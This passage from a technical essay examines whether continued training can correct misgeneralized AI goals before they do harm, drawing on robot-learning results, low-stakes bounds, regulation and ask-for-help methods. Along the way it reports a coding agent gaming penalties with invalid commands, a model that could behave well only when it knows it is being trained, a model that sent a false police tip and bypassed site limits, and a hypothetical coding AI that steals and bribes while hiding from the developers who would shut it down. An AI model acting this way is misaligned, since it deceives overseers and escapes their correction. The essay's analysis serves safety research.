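One of Byrnes's two exceptions is that an agent gets no reward information about situations it avoids. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls a general form of this problem the hot stove effect. Learners that repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first looked worse than they are.

Under the update rule that Byrnes relies on, an agent corrects its overestimates but can leave its underestimates in place. Suppose running straight to the end of a level is worth 5, a detour to the coin is worth 8, and the learning rate is 0.1. If the agent overestimates the straight run at 11, it keeps choosing it until, after seven attempts, the estimate drops below 8 and the agent switches to the detour. If it instead underestimates the detour at 2, it also runs straight. Seven detours would raise that estimate above 5,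 enough to make the agent switch, but it never takes one. If it took the detour at random in 5 percent of attempts, the correction would need about 140 attempts. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* proves that the bias remains even when learners choose the underestimated option less often without avoiding it entirely.

A misgeneralized goal can involve both errors. The CoinRun agent may overestimate the value of reaching the end of the level and underestimate the value of a coin on a high ledge. Continued training readily corrects the first estimate, but it corrects the second only if something other than that estimate brings the agent to the ledge.

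Cursor's coding agent similarly avoided penalties by asking questions instead of making risky edits. Because it made fewer edits, it got less feedback from users that could improve its editing. A model that can tell when it is being trained could behave as intended during training and pursue a different goal at other times, so the updates would have no bad behaviour to correct.

### Differences the reward cannot register

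More attempts do not help if the agent receives the same reward whichever goal it pursues. This can happen when the decisive evidence is out of view, as in the RRM-Bench-1K videos with hidden outcomes, or when the task description does not mention it. It can also happen when the agent practices only in levels that do not distinguish the right goal from the wrong one.

Engineers make some of these decisions before practice starts. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system for training robots with human help. The researchers chose cameras for each task, cropped the images to the area of interest and shrank them to 128 by 128 pixels. This makes learning faster, but a reward computed from a cropped image cannot depend on anything outside the crop. If a robot should take the cup from the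 left-hand shelf and the image shows only the cup in the gripper, taking it from either shelf earns the same reward. Fixing this takes another camera or a fuller description, because exploration would only produce more attempts with the same reward.

### Adding randomness

The simplest way to make a policy try a wider range of actions is to reward it for being unpredictable. The training objective includes a bonus τH(π), where the entropy H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a) is highest when all actions are equally likely. Mei and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, the policy approaches its target exponentially fast when the bonus is included, whereas without it the remaining shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps.

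That target policy, however, chooses each option with probability proportional to e^(r/τ), so it doesn't always choose the best one. In the example with scores of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.20, a τ of 0.2 leads to 49 percent of runs getting the coin, 44 percent pursuing the wrong goal and 7 percent ending in early death. The wrong goal no longer benefits from having been common at the start, but the bonus cannot make up for a reward that is nearly the same for both goals.

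Randomness in individual movements also rarely produces a different plan. If reaching the ledge takes five unusual decisions in a row and the agent makes each with a probability of 10 percent, it gets there in 0.001 percent of attempts. An exploration bonus can help by rewarding the agent for visiting unfamiliar situations, for example by adding c/√N(s) to the reward for a situation s it has visited N(s) times. This encourages the agent to return to the least familiar situations it has reached and explore further from there. But the bonus rewards anything new, so a robot could earn it by knocking over jars as well as by finding the right one. Denrell and March also point out that when learning is slow or imprecise enough to give unpromising options another chance, the learner persists longer with options that really are poor.

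### Demonstrations and human takeovers

People can supply the missing behaviour directly. HIL-SERL starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and an operator then watches the robot practise. If the arm gets stuck or is about to reach a state it cannot recover from, the operator briefly takes over with a 3D mouse. The system adds these corrections to both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience, and every training batch draws equally from the two collections. As a result, movements that the policy would almost never have produced make up a large share of the training data.

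The table shows success rates over 100 trials on two of the real tasks.

| Training | Insert a memory card | Assemble a car dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, no human help | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 200 demonstrations | 48% | 0% |
| Imitation of demonstrations and takeovers | 29% | 41% |
| HIL-SERL, with demonstrations and takeovers | 100% | 100% |

HIL-SERL took 1.5 hours to learn the memory card task and two hours for the dashboard task, and the operator intervened less as the policy improved. Its learning algorithm already adds randomness through an entropy bonus, so the first row shows that randomness alone was not enough on these tasks.

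Takeovers work less well when the policy starts out too weak. Dong and colleagues tested HIL-SERL on four tasks with more varied starting positions, and it succeeded in an average of only 5.5 out of 30 trials. Their own system, EXPO-FT, succeeded in all 30. Before practice starts, they train its policy by imitation, if necessary, until it succeeds about 40 percent of the time, so ten successes take about 25 attempts.

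Constant supervision takes a lot of human effort, so newer systems automate much of the help. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents AutoSERL, which guides the robot with a single demonstration. *UniIntervene* (2026) cut human interventions by 57 percent compared with HIL-SERL. In its successor, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a learned scheduler chooses between letting the policy act, steering the arm back to the path of a successful demonstration, and running a program written for the task. Too much help would leave the policy with too little practice, so the system regularly makes it work unassisted. Lin and colleagues compared all four systems on five real tasks.

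| System | Average success | Human intervention rate |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

Automated help is thus a good substitute for a person when the robot lacks skill, but less so when it has the wrong goal. UniIntervene steps in when the estimated future reward keeps falling, but the CoinRun agent's critic gave high estimates to the end of the level even without a coin, so such a critic might never trigger help. Steering the robot back to a demonstration could do harm if every demonstration ended at the right-hand wall. A human operator can recognize the wrong goal, but has to take over while the robot appears to be working smoothly.

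Training on corrections can also make the policy worse at what it already did well. In *FailPoint-X*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a person take over a simulated robot when it was failing, which took 14 hours of active control for 2,823 attempts. They then trained one copy of the policy to imitate the successful recoveries and another on the original demonstrations for the same number of updates. The copy trained on recoveries was 29.4 percentage points better at recovering from new failures, but its success rate from ordinary starting positions was 30.0 points lower than before training. Mixing in the original demonstrations reduced this loss to 16.5 points but also made the policy worse at recovering. The overall figures combine failures involving wrong objects and wrong placements with dropped objects, missed grasps and collisions.

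### Arranging the practice scenes

Developers can also change the situations so that the existing policy is likely to encounter the difference. They could start a CoinRun agent one jump away from a coin on a ledge, which might raise its success rate from 0.01 percent to 50 percent. They could also put the named object and a similar one within a robot's easy reach, so that ordinary variation in the robot's movements sometimes leads it to each object.

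This requires control over the scenes and some idea of what to vary. One of the level-selection methods in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* reduces the need for foresight by also editing levels at random. It could prevent the wrong goal even when none of the original training levels distinguished the two goals, as long as the edits could create levels that did. But when such a method measures the agent's shortfall against its own best attempts, a level where the agent has never reached the coin shows no shortfall, so the method does not prioritize it. Automatic selection can therefore fail for the same reason as ordinary exploration, which is that the agent never reached the coin. A simulator can calculate the true best result, but a robot in someone's kitchen can't do that or rearrange the kitchen at will.

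### More exploration means more untested actions

A policy that explores more also takes more actions that nobody has checked. Suppose a robot makes ten decisions a second and chooses 5 percent of them at random. It makes about five random movements in a ten-second attempt, and about 700 in 140 attempts. Most will be harmless, but Wan and colleagues note that a single wrong action can damage a robot's hardware. HIL-SERL therefore needs a low-level controller that keeps the arm safe even when the policy acts at random. Such a controller can limit force and speed, but it has no information about which objects the owner would mind losing.

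Demonstrations and takeovers avoid some of this risk because a person chooses the unfamiliar actions, and arranged scenes can use objects that are cheap to replace. An agent that explores during real work has neither protection, and some of its experiments may be irreversible. Developers therefore have good reason to restrict exploration in deployment, even though the intended and misgeneralized goals are most likely to lead to different behaviour there.

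## Whether correction comes before serious harm

Premise 4 is that updates replace the wrong goal before it does serious harm. An update can only follow the behaviour it corrects, so some harm comes first. The amount depends on how much harm a single decision can do and how many decisions the faulty policy makes before a corrected one replaces it.

### When late correction is good enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a case in which late correction does little damage. In a low-stakes setting, no small number of decisions matters much, so only average behaviour over long periods counts. "Long" here means much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The definition uses three quantities:

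- ρ is the most value that a single decision can lose.
- k is the update delay, counted in decisions. Developers can train the system on everything up to decision t before it makes decision t + k.
- T is the total number of decisions.

The aim is to keep the system's total loss within O(ρk√T) of that of an aligned model, one that does what its designers want. The O means that the extra loss grows no faster than ρk√T, apart from a constant factor. If the number of decisions, T, quadruples, the permitted extra loss only doubles, so the average extra loss per decision shrinks towards zero.

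A decision can have consequences much later, and the definition has to count them. Let U_t(y) be the expected value of the outcome if the system outputs y at decision t and behaves like an aligned model from then on. If y_t is the actual output and y*_t the aligned one, decision t loses

U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)

An aligned output at decision t + 1 continues the course used to calculate U_t(y_t), so U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}) = U_t(y_t). When the losses are added up, the intermediate terms therefore cancel, leaving a total shortfall of U_1(y*_1) − U_T(y_T). Training that makes each decision's loss small also makes this total small.

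Suppose a fleet of 100 robots makes 60,000 decisions a day, receives an updated policy once a day, and can lose at most 5 euros on any decision, perhaps by breaking a plate. Then ρk, the most the fleet can lose before an update, is 300,000 euros. A company could afford that if its robots handle far more value over the years. But the low-stakes assumption fails if the policy could choose an action that would probably cost 10 million euros, for instance by starting a fire in a warehouse, because the fire could happen before the first update. A decision with a one-in-a-million chance of starting the fire adds only 10 euros to ρ, since ρ measures expected losses.

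The formula describes how losses grow but does not forecast their size in euros. With a constant factor of 1, the bound for this fleet would exceed the largest possible loss, ρT, until the fleet had made k² = 3.6 billion decisions, which would take about 164 years. ρk is more useful to an operator.

Christiano's argument makes three strong assumptions. The first is that training can use the exact values U_t. Nobody can calculate these, partly because some consequences take years to appear, so Christiano would accept a system that does as well as an aligned one by the best available estimates. A pretrained reward is a much rougher estimate. The second assumption is that something like the √T bound applies to neural networks. Mathematicians have proved the bound only for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate valleys where training can get stuck. Neural networks do not have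 convex losses, but Christiano expects them to behave similarly if training finds an aligned model about as easily as an unaligned one. The third assumption is that no AI system can quickly corrupt the training process or take control from people.

Where these assumptions hold, distribution shift is not a separate problem. The system may do badly for a while after its situation changes, but it trains on the decisions that arise and loses little while it adapts. Hubinger's point that learning does not guarantee anything about the next action remains true, but the next action cannot do much harm. The outcome then depends on the objective, which for a deployed robot means it depends on premise 1.

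But a deployment can be unsafe even when each decision has low stakes. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days of small steps. AI systems could still make that world steadily worse if people did not understand what the systems were doing. Retraining would not help if the reward did not penalize any single step. For example, a household assistant rewarded for its owner's approval of each purchase might raise the owner's spending by a few euros every month.

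### A forest destroyed by an agent that never stopped learning

Shah and colleagues' simulated forest, Tree Gridworld, shows what can happen when a few decisions do matter. The agent moves around a ten-by-ten grid that starts with ten trees, and it gets a reward of 1 for each tree it cuts down. Nothing ever resets the forest, and the agent goes on acting and learning in it indefinitely. It does so in 256 copies of the forest at once, each of which fetches the latest policy every 128 steps. When n trees are standing, the chance that a new one appears is

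r = max( r_min, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11) )

With nine trees, a new one appears about every 3.5 steps on average, and with one tree, about every 11.5 steps. In an empty forest, the chance of a new tree at each step is only r_min, which the researchers set to one in a million. The best policy is therefore to cut sustainably, slowing down when trees are scarce.

At first, the agent moved at random and rarely cut anything, so the forests stayed nearly full. As it got better at cutting, its reward rose, which fitted "cut sustainably" and "cut as fast as possible" equally well. The agent learned something too close to the second. Soon after its reward peaked, most of the forests were empty, and it received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave the last trees standing. The forests then grew back, and by the end they usually held six to nine trees. Runs with other random seeds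 followed the same course.

When the researchers set r_min to zero, the agent again cut down every tree, and it never recovered. The learning algorithm was still running, but no action earns a reward in an empty forest.

More frequent updates would probably not have prevented the collapse. The agent is rewarded as soon as it cuts a tree, but the harm from losing the forest comes later, so the early updates kept making it better at cutting. The evidence that distinguished the two goals came from that harm. Having many copies of the forest also helped the agent recover. With 256 empty forests, a tree appears in one of them about every 3,900 steps, but an agent with a single forest would have waited about a million steps.

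### What the update delay consists of

A deployed system's update delay, k, is the number of decisions it makes between a fault's first appearance and the release of a corrected policy. That period can include noticing the fault, collecting data about it, training, checking the result and getting permission to release it.

If the reward already scores a faulty behaviour low, an automatic training loop does not need anyone to notice the fault. If the reward does not, as when Cursor's coding agent issued invalid commands on purpose, correction has to wait until a person notices. This can take a long time even when the behaviour is public. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the model's task was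 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them, which CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates to October 7, 81 days after the tip was sent.

The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the tip did little damage. The reports do not establish why the model sent it, and the case is relevant here only for its timing. If a fault in the robot fleet went unnoticed for 81 days, the fleet would make 4.86 million decisions in that time, and the maximum possible loss would rise from 300,000 to 24.3 million euros.

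Developers take even longer to notice a problem if the system has a reason to hide what it does. Shah and colleagues imagine a programming system whose misgeneralized goal is to have people click "merge" on its code. At first, the best way to achieve this is to write useful code. Once the system understands that its developers would shut it down for obvious misbehaviour, it breaks into other computers to steal money for bribes, but only when it is confident that nobody will notice.

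#### Halting and retraining

People can stop a system much faster than they can retrain it. Anthropic responded in both ways to the false tip and similar incidents. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, and Fortune adds that it was modifying its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. A restriction on access works as soon as it is in place, whatever the model has learned. Some stops come before the harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

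If people stop the fleet as soon as they notice a fault, only the decisions made before the stop can do harm, and the weeks of retraining only interrupt service. But stopping doesn't change the goal, so the CoinRun agent would go back to running to the right as soon as someone restarted it. Some systems also can't freeze immediately. A robot carrying a hot pan, for example, first has to put it down somewhere safe. And halting still requires someone or something to recognize the fault. A classifier that detects escape attempts would not stop a robot that puts a book on the wrong shelf.

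#### Collecting data, training and checking

The rarer a fault is, the longer it takes to collect data about it. If it appears in one of every 10,000 decisions, it occurs six times a day across the fleet, and collecting 100 examples takes about 17 days. Halting the fleet would stop new examples from coming in, so developers would have to recreate the situation in a simulator or a test kitchen.

Training is often the shortest part. It took less than a day for Cursor's coding agent and for most of the robots described earlier.

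Checking can easily take longer, and skipping it is risky because an update can make a policy much worse, as one did in Wu and colleagues' drawer task. If a policy still has a fault that appears with probability p in each trial, the chance that the fault never shows up in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault has an independent probability p of appearing in each trial, the chance of never seeing it falls below 5 percent after about 3/p trials. For a fault that appears on average once in 10,000 trials, that is about 30,000 trials, which would take a robot three and a half days at ten seconds each.

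If someone takes a week to notice the fault, the total delay in this example is about four weeks. Training takes only a few hours of that, so a faster learning algorithm would hardly shorten the delay. A reward model that detected the fault would help far more, because nobody would have to notice the fault or label examples.

### Permission to release an update

In many uses, a company can release an update whenever it likes. Rules for riskier uses can add further delay, and legislators have begun to make allowances for systems that keep learning.

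The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before a high-risk system goes on the market. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and safety functions in products such as lifts. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

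When a system continues to learn after release, Article 43 does not count changes to it and its performance as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires these systems to be designed so that biased outputs are as unlikely as possible to influence later inputs. Otherwise, a hiring system that learned from its own past selections could reinforce its mistakes.

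These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Continued training only partly fits the exception. A provider can state in advance that a policy will update every night on a particular reward, and the limits within which its performance may change, but it cannot describe the correction of a goal that nobody yet knows is wrong. The Act does not specify whether describing the training method would cover such a correction. Stopping a system, by contrast, requires no new assessment. Under the Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it, and providers who have reason to think that a system no longer complies must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it.

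The United States already has a similar arrangement for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before significantly changing a device. For the most common type of application, the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers. Under a law passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan for approval along with the device.

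The FDA finalized its guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each update, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application, as long as they follow the plan and the device keeps its intended use. For example, a manufacturer might retrain scan-reading software on images from a new type of scanner, provided the software's accuracy stays above a stated level.

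These plans suit capability failures that manufacturers can expect, such as poor results with a new scanner. A wrong goal is harder to plan for. Shah and colleagues mention a skin lesion classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. A plan would have covered the correction only if the manufacturer had thought of testing photographs without rulers. Both the EU and the US rules allow faster updates only if manufacturers foresee what will need correcting, but continued training was meant to spare designers from having to do that.

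### Limiting actions and releasing in stages

Operators can also reduce ρ, the largest loss a single decision can cause. They can give a shopping assistant a spending limit, restrict the force of a robot's gripper, or move deleted files to a folder from which people can recover them. These limits work regardless of the policy's goal or how long an update takes. They have to cover totals as well as single actions, because 60,000 purchases of 5 euros cost 300,000 euros. Their main weakness is that someone has to anticipate the danger. For example, a force limit won't stop a robot from putting a family's only copy of a photograph in the recycling, because that takes little force.

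A staged release reduces the number of decisions that a faulty policy makes before it is replaced. If only one of the 100 robots receives a new policy at first, it makes 600 decisions a day and can cause at most 3,000 euros in losses a day. A fault that appears once in 10,000 decisions then takes 17 days on average to appear. After that, each further day of delay puts only a hundredth as much value at risk as a full release would. The robot may also work in a kitchen where the fault never appears, so the first group should cover varied conditions.

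Staging cannot protect against a change that affects every copy after the full release. Shah and colleagues' restaurant-booking assistant would have passed any staged release before the pandemic. They point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a major war or the low price of clean water in rich countries. If one of these features changed, a few AI systems might fail. Those failures could move the world further from the conditions other systems were trained in, causing more failures.

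### Asking for help before acting

An agent that asks a person before it acts in an unfamiliar situation can receive guidance before the mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when this can work. In their model, μ_t is the chance that the agent avoids a catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, at decision t, provided that none has happened before. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product

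μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The chance of avoiding catastrophe over many decisions is the product of the chances at each one, so small risks matter much more than in Christiano's low-stakes setting, where the results of individual decisions are added together. An agent that is 99.99 percent safe at each decision has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 10,000 decisions without a catastrophe, although its average performance looks excellent.

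The agent can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent cannot become almost as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often. In the worst case, it either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one.

It becomes possible under two conditions. The mentor's policy has to belong to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. And what the mentor does in one situation has to be nearly as safe in similar ones. If π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any other situation x′

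|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the situations and L is a constant. The agent can then act alone in situations close to those it has asked about, and ask in the rest. It learns only from the mentor's actions and never sees a reward, so errors in a pretrained reward could not mislead it.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the guarantee to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some changes are permanent. It illustrates why such agents need help with an example in which an agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't learn which is which without trying one. Some earlier guarantees avoid this problem by comparing an agent with other policies only in the situations the agent has brought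 about. By that standard, an agent that has destroyed a forest where nothing regrows is performing optimally, because no policy could now do better.

The new guarantee is weak when situations are complex. The agent's total shortfall compared with the mentor can grow as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. After a million decisions, and ignoring constants, this allows an average shortfall of about 3 percent of the maximum reward if n is 1, but 53 percent if n is 10. A camera image usually needs many more dimensions than that.

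#### Agents that ask too late

Similarity is also a poor guide in some cases of goal misgeneralization. Moving the coin in CoinRun changes only a few pixels, but it changes what the agent should do. Trinh and colleagues tested whether a CoinRun agent with the usual wrong goal would ask for help at the right time. The agent could hand over any step to an expert, a second agent trained with randomly placed coins.

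In one group of methods, the agent asked for help whenever its action probabilities showed that it was unsure. Across 1,000 test levels, this improved performance even when the agent asked very rarely, but most of the requests came at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. A detector for unusual situations did better than these methods when it used the agent's internal representation of the scene, but only slightly better when it used the raw images. Asking at random moments was clearly better than asking when unsure and about as good as the detector, probably because many of the random requests came early in the level.

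To see how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two separate networks on the test levels to decide when to ask. Both did far better than any other method. The network given the game's images asked in 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The network given only the agent's internal representation asked more often without a coin (13.4 percent) than with one (6.1 percent), and tended to ask near ledges. The representation apparently did not include the coin.

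Uncertainty is a poor warning of a misgeneralized goal because it can come after the mistake. In CoinRun, the agent has no reason to be unsure when it passes the coin, because nothing it learned depends on the coin. It becomes unsure later, when it reaches the wall and the level doesn't end. Asking late does no harm in CoinRun, but a robot that asked only after throwing something away would be too late to prevent the loss.

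Danesh, Trinh and colleagues later found similar problems in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (2025), which compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including games and simulated robot tasks, and penalized the agent for using the expert. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. In ten environments, a policy that had trained with the expert under the test conditions did substantially better. Such training would be unrealistic before deployment, but Danesh and colleagues note that an agent that keeps learning could train this way. Continued training could therefore teach an agent when to ask, although the agent would have to make some mistakes first.

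Another approach is to train several models that all fit the training data and ask a person when the models disagree. Shah and colleagues list this among possible remedies but warn that requiring unanimity may make a system too cautious. In CoinRun, this approach would reveal the problem if one model went for the moved coin while another ran past it, but not if all of them had learned to run right, which is a real possibility.

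#### Learning to ask good questions

Agents built from language models can ask questions in words, but they often fail to. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 programming and database tasks with gaps, ambiguities or contradictions that an agent would discover only as it worked. Four leading models from early 2026 solved 75 to 89 percent of the tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but only 4 to 24 percent when they had to ask for what was missing. They tended to make confident assumptions instead of asking.

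The researchers trained a medium-sized model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the share of its questions that were relevant and the share of gaps it resolved. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one type of task to the other. Newer models may also do better without special training. But an attentive agent could discover the gaps in these tasks, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal may find nothing missing.

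A model can also learn the wrong rule for when to ask questions. Shah and colleagues showed the language model Gopher ten examples of arithmetic with two unknown numbers, in which the computer asked for each unknown before answering. When they asked Gopher to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before every answer.

Needless questions use up the human attention that the method depends on. If the robot fleet asked about 1 percent of its 60,000 daily decisions, and each answer took 30 seconds, a person would spend five hours a day answering. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may approve a harmful one without reading it.
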